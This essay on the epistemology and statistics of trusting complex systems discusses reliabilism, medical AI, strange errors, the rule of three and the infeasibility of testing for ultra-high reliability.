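# Is Accuracy Across Many Situations Enough to Trust a Complex System?

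## What does the standard say, and why can't everything be tested?

The broad-accuracy standard is the view that trust in a system is justified if a high proportion of its results are correct across many varied situations. A hospital applies this standard when it buys a thermometer because the model has read correctly on thousands of patients, as does a bank when it puts payment software into service after a long and varied run of trial transactions. Neither has tested the product in every situation it could meet. Nobody could do that for a complex system, which is why so many people fall back on the standard. Whether they are right to do so is a question both for epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief, and for the statistics and engineering of testing.

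The closest philosophical theory to this standard is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, ordinary eyesight justifies the beliefs it produces since they are mostly true, while wishful thinking often produces false beliefs and so does not justify them. The process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, but not necessarily always, and the theory sets no exact threshold.

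### Reliability and trust

In *How to Think about Reliability* (1995), the philosopher William Alston defines reliability as a tendency, like elasticity, without taking a side on the theory built on it. A rubber band is elastic even if nobody ever stretches it. Similarly, an atlas may be perfectly reliable though no one opens it, and a new thermometer is already reliable or unreliable before its first reading. Reliability depends on the results a thing would give over a suitable range of cases. Its record so far is evidence of that tendency, and Alston calls counting successes the most direct way of finding out, but the record can be misleading. If a clock has stopped at ten past four and someone happens to check it twice at that time, it will be right both times even though it is unreliable.

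A suitable range of cases must meet two conditions, as in any kind of sampling. There must be enough cases, and how many are enough depends on how much the subject matter varies. A survey of opinions, for example, needs a far larger sample than the measurement of an atomic weight. The cases must also vary in the ways that could matter, so that only the ability under test explains the results. A test made up entirely of easy sums shows little about someone's ability at arithmetic. Human eyesight would fail badly in a laboratory full of perfect fakes, and most other ways of forming beliefs would fail somewhere too. Alston doesn't count such failures against them, just as we wouldn't fault a thermometer because it would misread the temperature on the sun. He requires a high proportion of truths only over "a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter".

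Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, adopted this wording as a sensible summary, even though they aimed to show that process reliabilism fails. The wording is deliberately loose. Alston concedes that it doesn't precisely define which situations are typical, and that what counts as typical can change with technology. Philosophers and engineers still dispute which range of situations should count.

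Justified trust means relying on a system, without checking each result, because the evidence for it is good enough for what is at stake. Reliability alone does not justify trust. The brand-new thermometer may be perfectly reliable, but a nurse would still have no grounds for relying on it. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, makes the same point about a download from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe merely because it happens to carry no virus. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, include this need for grounds in their definition of a dependable system, which is one that can deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Dependability in their sense includes safety as well as reliability, which they define as continuity of correct service. Their criterion also covers both how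 often failures occur and how severe they are, so it takes the stakes into account.

Trust between people is stronger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, the philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, but a friend who forgets a promised wake-up call has done something worse. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* replies that climbers do speak of trusting a rope, and proposes that one kind of trust is no longer asking whether a thing will hold. That is close to justified trust without the demand for evidence. Testing doesn't require settling whether trust must be open to betrayal, but it matters that we trust people and instruments on different grounds. Someone who trusts a friend in a wholly new situation can rely on the friend's goodwill or sense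 of obligation. A thermometer has neither, so trust in it has to rest entirely on evidence about how it performs or how it was built.

### The vocabulary of testing

Engineers measure unreliability by the failure rate, the probability of failure per use or per hour of operation. A car that fails to start one time in 500 has a failure rate of 0.002 per start. The right unit depends on the system's job, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Failures per hour is a suitable measure for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is idle almost all the time, so the more useful measure is the probability that it fails when needed.

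A system's failure rate depends on how it is used. The same car may start every morning for a commuter in Lisbon and fail weekly for a postal worker in northern Norway. A system's operational profile describes the situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

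Some situations, known as the tail, are so rare that an ordinary sample contains few or none of them. Ten years of readings from a river gauge have about a nine in ten chance of missing a once-in-a-century flood. Software can have a very long tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

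Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of situation, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include. It can be complete by one measure and poor by another. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a car whose air bags went off if the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving. Engineers caught the fault by simulating the electronics. Testing the radio, the brake and the windows one at a time would have covered all three controls but missed the fault. This is why some test methods aim to cover combinations.

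The last term is opacity. A system is opaque when nobody can follow its workings step by step. For example, an e-mail filter that learned from millions of messages moves an invoice to the junk folder, and neither the recipient nor the people who built the filter can trace why. Nguyen mentions machine-learning algorithms among the artifacts that exceed their makers' understanding. Results are nearly all the evidence we have about such systems, so the broad-accuracy standard matters most for them.

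### Why nobody can test everything

The obvious way to avoid depending on a sample would be to test every case. Take a program whose whole input is ten whole numbers, each stored in 16 bits (binary digits). Each number has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so the number of possible inputs is

(2^16)^10 = 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48.

A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need about 1.5 × 10^39 seconds, or 4.6 × 10^31 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Wheeler, who gives the example of the ten numbers in a tutorial for programmers, calls such a program trivial, and it is by the standards of working software. Faster machines barely help, because a thousandfold increase in speed allows only ten more bits of input to be tested in the same time (2^10 is about a thousand).

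This count also assumes that the program stores no data between runs. If it does, a result may depend on earlier inputs, and a complete test must include every possible sequence of inputs, as the National Research Council points out. Two successive runs already give 2^320 cases. The number grows further if timing matters, for example when two signals can arrive almost together in either order.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) gives a smaller, real example. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications per second, it would take about seven months, but present-day processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2^128 pairs of those at the same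 speed would take about 10^22 years. Dijkstra also pointed out that the multiplier will perform practically none of the possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users want every one of them to be right because they don't know in advance which ones they will need.

From this he concluded that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". This is a claim about proof, and it holds for any test that leaves cases out. It doesn't apply to a component small enough to test completely, where the National Research Council holds that testing amounts to proof. Even an incomplete test provides some evidence. A thousand correct multiplications of randomly chosen pairs all but rule out a circuit that fails one time in ten, but the circuit could still fail on a single pair, or on some small class of pairs that nobody thought to try.

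Engineers have long trusted beams and bridges on the basis of a few tests. If they measure how far a steel beam bends under one tonne and then under two, the bend under a tonne and a half will lie in between. Parnas (1985) gives the mathematical reason in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a critique of the software that the American missile-defence programme would have needed. Continuous functions describe such systems, so a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output, and the system holds "no hidden surprises" within its normal operating range. Engineers can therefore infer from a few measurements how the system behaves between them.

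Digital systems give no such assurance. When signed whole numbers are stored in 16 bits in the usual way, adding 1 to 32,766 gives 32,767, but adding 1 to 32,767 gives −32,768. Interpolation from smaller numbers would not predict that. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, so a tester cannot find them just by increasing the load. This was less of a problem when digital devices had few internal states, because engineers could test them all. Parnas adds that computer hardware still avoids the worst of the problem because it repeats small units, each simple enough to test exhaustively. Software has far more states and very little repetition.

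Jackson concludes that a successful test on one input "says nothing" about a similar but distinct one. The test indeed guarantees nothing about the second input, but the claim goes too far if it means that the test provides no evidence. A program that has correctly sorted ten thousand assorted lists will very probably sort the next one correctly. That expectation assumes that the program treats the new list in the same way as the old ones. Physics supports this assumption for the beam, but somebody has to find other support for it in the program's case, perhaps by reading the code.

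### The argument in steps

The usual case for the broad-accuracy standard starts from these impossibilities. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can test a complex system in every situation it might meet.
2. People must rely on some complex systems all the same.
3. Therefore a high proportion of correct results over many varied situations is enough to justify trust in a system.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the third does not follow from them. They show only that if trust in a complex system is ever justified, something short of complete testing must justify it. Broad accuracy is one candidate, and knowledge of how the system works is another. For some systems, nothing available may be good enough. The National Research Council expected that society would want software that nobody could yet make as dependable as it needed to be. The word "must" in the second step does not help either,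 because needing to rely on something is not evidence that it will work. A walker fleeing a forest fire has an excellent reason to cross a rope bridge, even with no reason to think it will hold.

To reach its conclusion, the argument must also assume either that the untested cases resemble the tested ones in whatever determines success, or that failures among them are tolerable. The second assumption is enough for a spelling checker, since a missed typo does little harm. Failures in the software that flies an airliner are not tolerable, so the argument for trusting it depends on the resemblance. The record of results cannot establish that resemblance on its own, however long and varied it is, because it contains only tested cases. The link to untested cases comes from how the testers chose the tested ones, or from something they know about the system besides its results.

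## Why might broad accuracy be enough?

Defenders of the broad-accuracy standard can point out that people rely, with good reason, on things whose workings they don't know. A young child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, though she knows nothing about retinas or optic nerves. Adults can also be justified in trusting their memory of what they had for breakfast, though most don't know how memory works. If justification required knowing the mechanism, hardly anyone before modern physiology would have had a justified belief, and few people would have one today.

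Process reliabilism explains why such beliefs are still justified. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, rejected the common assumption that people with a justified belief must be able to say what justifies it, and he left open whether they even know that it is justified. He argued that justification depends on the process that causes the belief, since even a belief that cannot be false may be unjustified if it has a bad cause. Nelson, for example, might believe a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief cannot be false, because mathematical truths are necessary, but nobody would call it justified.

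Goldman's examples of good processes include eyesight, memory and sound reasoning, and his examples of bad ones include wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, finds it suggestive that reliability separates the two groups. He adds that the theory explains why anyone should care about justification, since people want true beliefs and reliable processes tend to produce them. But he points out that perception and memory usually supply good evidence as well, so the examples alone cannot settle whether reliability or evidence makes the beliefs justified.

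On the simplest version of Goldman's theory, a nurse with an untested thermometer has a justified belief about a patient's temperature as long as the thermometer is reliable. Justified trust also requires evidence, but a defender of broad accuracy can take from Goldman that this evidence may be about results alone, not the mechanism. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) borrow his example of an espresso machine. Another good cup tomorrow is more likely if today's came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck. The drinker needs some reason to think the machine is reliable, but a varied record of good cups can provide it without any knowledge of how the machine works.

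### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism applies Goldman's idea to opaque computer systems. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters to justifying its result. A program may therefore be opaque to its users but not to its author, and a user may come to understand it after a month's study. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know all those elements.

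Most computing in science is essentially opaque to humans. Durán and Formanek explain that to justify a result by inspection, a person must have access to every step and be able to check them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a processor's basic circuits can do this for a program that only prints a greeting. But many processors carry out more than a billion steps a second. Even with a complete record, a person checking one step per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to check a billion steps.

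If justification required that kind of inspection, nobody could justifiably believe a computed weather forecast. Durán and Formanek propose instead that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They depart from Goldman by expecting researchers to give reasons for relying on the methods used to establish a simulation's reliability. Goldman does not require anyone to show that a process is reliable. The reasons researchers give depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

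They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and the judgement of experts. Verification compares a program with the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and validation compares its output with measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. Their example is two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts, and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill, which the modellers traced to its cruder treatment of contacts. Agreement of this kind is evidence of reliability, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the initial conditions, because both simulations started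 from the same ones.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He distinguishes three kinds of reliability indicator, which concern technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. In 2020 a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19.

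Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, how data is handled, tests on data unlike the training data, and the use of methods with a good track record. BenevolentAI's search method had a good track record. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses, did badly on the same indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safeguard against a software failure.

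Scientific practice concerns whether an algorithm uses established knowledge from the relevant science. BenevolentAI linked diseases, genes and drugs through accepted biological mechanisms, so a pharmacologist could assess the reasons for its suggestion. Durán thinks that if a program had made the same suggestion merely from patterns in data, researchers should not have believed it until clinical trials and wider medical knowledge supported it. Social scrutiny came after the announcement, when other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be most dangerous for people with poor immunity. The team that had used BenevolentAI largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug.

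An accuracy score is therefore only one part of one kind of indicator. Durán calls good performance necessary but not sufficient. He gives the example of a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95 times in 100. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán objects that the program has no connection with anything that law, psychology or social science has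 established about crime, so its score is no reason to believe that a particular stranger is a criminal.

A defender of broad accuracy can agree with Durán about this program. A set of 1,850 identity photos does not cover a wide variety of situations, and Durán doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more diverse set. He is less convincing about Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed how they move. Accurate predictions do not prove a theory true, but they are often all that people need. Someone who only wanted to know where Mars would appear next month could rely on Ptolemy's astronomy.

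Durán doesn't explain how to weigh his indicators or what to do when they conflict, so a hospital cannot learn from him how much expert approval would make up for thin testing. Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise a deeper problem in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Past success and expert approval are good grounds for trust when a profession already agrees on how to use a tool, but machine learning often disrupts that agreement. For instance, people still dispute how far judges should rely on computed risk estimates. In such fields, computational reliabilism may presuppose the settled standards it is meant to provide.

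### The argument from medicine

Medicine offers stronger support for relying on accuracy, because doctors have long had to trust results before they could explain them. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this fact to argue against requiring all medical AI to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors seldom have the nearly complete knowledge of causes that lets structural engineers explain their decisions. A doctor's judgement about a patient may also be as opaque as an AI system's, since it draws on associations that the doctor cannot fully put into words.

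Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, they stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. London concludes that careful measurement of results should take priority over a plausible account of the mechanism. Choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to avoidable deaths.

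Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use computational reliabilism to reach a similar view. They imagine an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain. The comparison is imperfect because some people do understand the physics of scanners, which is a separate reason to trust the machines.

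Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both groups can accept the warning, so its accuracy does not determine what they should do. Similarly, the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

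The medical argument supports broad accuracy only so far as an accuracy score resembles a clinical trial. What a score guarantees is a matter of statistics, as Grote and colleagues explain. Suppose that testers draw N cases at random from some population of cases, and that the developers have not used any of them to build the program. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, then limits the chance that the accuracy on the sample will differ from the accuracy over the whole population by d or more:

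P(difference ≥ d) ≤ 2e^(−2Nd²).

With 10,000 cases and d = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. So before drawing the sample, the testers know that the chance that the score will be off by two percentage points or more is less than one in a thousand. They need to know nothing about how the program works, which makes this the best mathematical argument that broad accuracy is enough. But the guarantee covers only cases from the same population, and it no longer holds if the developers use the test cases to choose between versions of the program.

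A randomised trial instead measures what happens to patients if doctors use a treatment. Researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison group, so only the treatment or chance can make the groups differ. With enough patients, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference in health. In a trial of a diagnostic program, the treatment is doctors' use of the program. Grote and colleagues point out that standard tests of machine learning cannot establish whether doctors make more reliable decisions with a program's help. Ideally, researchers would run a trial to find out.

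Durán describes a study in which Rich Caruana and colleagues examined programs that predicted which pneumonia patients were in most danger. They found that an accurate one rated people with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the program's predictions to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made them correct. A trial that counted deaths could have revealed this harm, but testing on more records from the same hospitals could not, because the program would have scored well on any number of them.

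### People and their driving tests

In many countries, a new driver gets a licence by passing a written exam and a road test of an hour or less. The blog post *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* observes that AI systems could easily pass the same tests. Few people would license them on that basis, however. A defender of broad accuracy may suspect a double standard, because if an hour of competent driving justifies trust in a teenager, thousands of hours in varied conditions should justify at least as much trust in a machine.

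The test alone, however, proves very little about the teenager. alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, gives a rough figure of one death per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A candidate who covers 20 miles has driven one five-millionth of that distance, which is too little to show that the candidate will almost never kill anyone. Examiners can rely on such a short test because they already know a lot about how people generalise. A candidate who brakes for a woman with a pram will also brake for a man in a wheelchair or a child in a pumpkin costume, even if neither appeared on the route. The blog post explains the apparent double standard by saying that we trust candidates both because they passed and because they are human.

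Human skill is only part of the reason the death rate is low. Readers of alyssavance's post replied that drivers can correct most bad decisions with a later one, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles that make human crashes rarer and less harmful. The death rate therefore reflects drivers, cars and roads together. A machine that replaces the driver would use safeguards designed for human mistakes rather than its own.

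In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) use the term "strange error" for mistakes that no person would expect. These errors result from changes in the input that people don't notice or think irrelevant, and they would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the right answer. They can occur without any attempt to trick the machine. For example, researchers have collected ordinary photographs from the internet that cause radical mistakes in a standard image classifier. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine a program that can identify hundreds of neurological diseases but, because of some inscrutable pattern in the data, diagnoses meningitis in a patient who has a brain tumour.

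Rathkopf and Heinrichs use another imaginary case to show why they think error rates do not settle how much trust a system deserves. An oncologist judges 950 cases in 1,000 correctly, a program judges 990 correctly, and the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the program's lower error rate does not by itself make its verdict better justified. People who hear that an expert is wrong one time in 20 can guess roughly what the mistakes are like, because they are prone to the same sorts of mistake. They cannot do this for a machine that groups things differently than people do. A person who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a machine's second choice may be nothing like an elephant. So an expert and a machine with the same error rate may not deserve the same trust.

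A defender of broad accuracy can reasonably argue that a strange error is no worse than a familiar one if both are equally grave and equally frequent, since a patient who dies after a strange misdiagnosis is no worse off than one who dies after a familiar one. In the oncology example, the doctor makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the program makes 10, so the program does less harm unless its average error is at least five times as harmful. People also tend to overlook the familiar errors that machines avoid, such as driving drunk. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede part of this. They consider a rule against using any system whose errors could exceed a set degree of strangeness, but they object that following it would almost certainly mean rejecting some accurate systems in favour of less accurate ones. That is hard to justify where accuracy affects the outcome more than strangeness does. They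 add that nobody could be certain that a system met the rule, because tests cover only a sample of inputs.

The defender's answer assumes that someone knows how serious and how frequent the errors are, and strangeness makes both harder to know. Ten errors in 1,000 cases gives a good estimate of the error rate in further cases of the same kind. With an oncologist, our general knowledge of people helps us extend that estimate to somewhat different patients and guess how bad the worst mistake will be. With a machine prone to strange errors, we have to rely almost entirely on the sample. Strangeness also affects whether anyone catches an error. A nurse would question a dose a thousand times too high, but a plausible wrong diagnosis could slip through in an easy case where no doctor would think to ask for a second opinion. Humphreys goes further, arguing that an egregious error counts against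 a system's reliability however rare it is. Durán disputes this view in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025).

### Where the case is strongest

The case for broad accuracy is strongest when the loss from any one error is limited. If no error can cause a loss greater than L, and errors occur in at most a proportion p of uses, then the average loss per use is at most p × L, however strange the errors. Suppose a postal service uses a machine to read handwritten addresses. The machine misreads one address in 100, and a misdirected letter never costs more than two pounds to put right. The average loss is then at most two pence a letter, and the postal service doesn't need to know why the machine misread a 7 as a 1. The service may still want a person to read the label on a parcel containing a blood sample, because misdirecting it could do much more harm.

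People have to estimate p, so the case is also stronger if they see the results of a large number of uses. A sorting office handles thousands of letters a day, and many of the misdirected ones come back. Errors are much harder to count for a program that advises against surgery, since nobody operates on those patients to find out whether it was right.

Conditions must also stay much as they were during the test, because the statistical guarantee covers only the population the testers sampled. Handwriting changes slowly enough for last year's error rate to be a fair guide to this year's, but medicine can change faster. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of Covid-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated, so an unchanged program that diagnosed the disease from those symptoms would have become less accurate.

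Correcting errors quickly limits the damage when conditions do change. If the sorting office checks a few hundred letters every evening, it will soon notice that the machine misreads a new style of postcode. The office can still be justified in trusting the machine, since nobody has to check every letter. It can switch to sorting by hand the next morning and lose little more than a day's work, if it still employs people who know how.

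## How much does a long record without failure prove?

The postal service can estimate its machine's error rate because it sees many errors. Testers of safer systems often see none, so they have to estimate the failure rate from the length of the clean record alone.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it works n times running is

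P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation is close as long as p is small. A ticket machine that jams one time in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of selling 100 tickets without a jam, but only a 5 per cent chance of selling 300. An owner who has seen 300 sales go smoothly can therefore be fairly confident that the machine jams less than one time in 100.

If a system's failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n tests is about e^(−np). Setting this to 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The confidence figure describes the method. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95 in 100 runs of n tests would include a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

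The rule holds only if the tests are independent, the system does not change during testing, the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use, and testers notice every failure.

Showing that a system is moderately reliable takes a manageable number of tests. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that a safety system must respond to about 4,600 demands without failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 takes 46,000 demands, and engineers ran a test of that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. A real reactor would take far longer than its working life to produce that many demands, but a simulator can produce them quickly.

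Small programs can be tested more extensively. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says it takes 4.61 million tests without a failure to show, again with 99 per cent confidence, that a program's failure rate is below one in a million. His own test set-up ran 320 cases a second on each processor core for a control program already in service, so a 32-core computer could run all 4.61 million in under eight minutes. Most of the testing time went on checking the answers, and he notes that for some programs it may be difficult to write an automatic check that covers every requirement.

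Even a million clean tests may be too few for a system that people use heavily. Suppose a messaging service delivers one message in ten million to the wrong person. Its developers send a million trial messages before launch. The chance that every one arrives correctly is

(1 − 10^(−7))^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So about nine times in ten the developers will see a perfect record. If customers then send a billion messages a day, about 100 will be misdirected daily. The developers didn't do anything wrong, but they could have anticipated this risk using the rule of three. By that rule, a million clean tests show only that the failure rate is below three in a million, which allows up to 3,000 misdirected messages a day. To support a claim of less than one a day, they would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

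Whether 100 misdirected messages a day matters depends on what the messages contain. The service is at least 99.99999 per cent accurate whatever they contain, and no affordable test before launch could have distinguished it from a service that misdirected a tenth as many messages.

### When the target is one in a billion

Some systems have to meet much stricter targets. The most frequently quoted, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is from civil aviation, where critical systems must have fewer than 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that rate, they calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over a 30-year lifetime has about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

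In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar figure by testing. They took a system with a failure probability of 10^(−9) for a ten-hour flight and assumed a constant failure rate. Its mean time to failure is then

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10^(−9)) ≈ 10^10 hours.

With one unit on test, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years. Testing ten units at once would cut that to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten units.

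Even these figures understate the problem, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, the system would have to run without failure for about three times as long to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target.

Testing faster than real time helps a great deal when a tester can run inputs much faster than the system receives them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a day and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so running each in a tenth of a second saves no time. Ashmore, who is generally optimistic about testing, also makes an exception for software that runs continuously. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million per hour would require 4.61 million hours of testing, or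 about 526 years on one machine.

These results concern what testing can show before a system enters service. They don't rule out building such a system. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using many copies for a long time, and they were already relying on the switches before they had that evidence.

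### Why repairs don't rescue the estimate

Real testing rarely produces a clean record from the start. The program fails, a programmer finds and corrects the fault, and testing resumes. If failures become rarer, it seems reasonable to extend the trend to predict how reliable the program will be. Engineers have statistical models for this, and Littlewood and Strigini consider them accurate in many cases where the reliability target is modest.

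For stricter targets, the trend flattens too early. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After every tenth failure they estimated the mean time to the next one:

| Failures so far | Total testing time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
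| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini consistently report the same pattern in their other work.

The explanation is that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Testing tends to find the frequent ones first, and removing them makes a large difference. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood reproduces data from nine large IBM products. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, which each showed about once in 5,000 years. Faults in the most frequent class each showed about once in 19 months and made up roughly 1 per cent of the total or less.

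A program with a thousand of the rarest faults, each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years, would fail about once in five years. That may be too often for a railway signal, but fixing one of the faults would reduce the failure rate by only a thousandth. Finding all of them by waiting for failures would take many times 5,000 years.

Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to an experiment with six small programs. In one program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend line to these results and extended it to the aviation target. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are very rough because they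 assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, but the testing would be impractical even if they were 100 times too high.

Repairs also create a problem, even for modest targets, because a programmer who corrects one fault may introduce another, possibly a far worse one. Most of the models assume that repairs always work, or average over the bad ones. That is tolerable for an office program, but in a safety system the latest repair is what matters, and the earlier trend gives no assurance that it was sound. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that repairs to some large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

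Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the clean tests since the last repair. A team that finds a fault on test 45,999 of 46,000 would have to start from zero. This discards some information, since a program with a one-line correction is usually much like the previous version. But the team can use the earlier results only if it has a reason, beyond those results, to believe that the correction had no effect elsewhere.

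### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people usually want to know something more direct, such as how likely the system is to run through next year without failing. Answering that requires Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it using the evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion. They represent this with a flat prior, which treats every value of the failure rate λ as equally plausible. If the rate is λ, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this chance, and after rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the observer's belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt). To find the chance of surviving a further s hours, the observer averages e^(−λs) over that belief:

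P(survives s more hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), integrating from λ = 0 to ∞.

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After a year without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another year, but only about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another ten. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to see the program run that long without failing.

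Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. Under this prior, a rate of 1,000 failures an hour is as plausible as one failure in 1,000 hours, though hardly anyone would run a long test on a program that failed 1,000 times an hour. A prior that favours low rates gives better odds. For instance, if the prior is proportional to 1/√λ, then after t hours without failure the chance of surviving another t hours rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the system has an even chance of lasting another 3t hours. This improvement doesn't help much when the test and the target differ by a factor of a million.

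An observer with a strong prior belief can be confident after a short test, but most of that confidence came before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is an even chance that a program will survive a million hours, and the program has passed a 1,000-hour test. An observer who now believes it meets the target had already put its chance of surviving that long at 46 per cent before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

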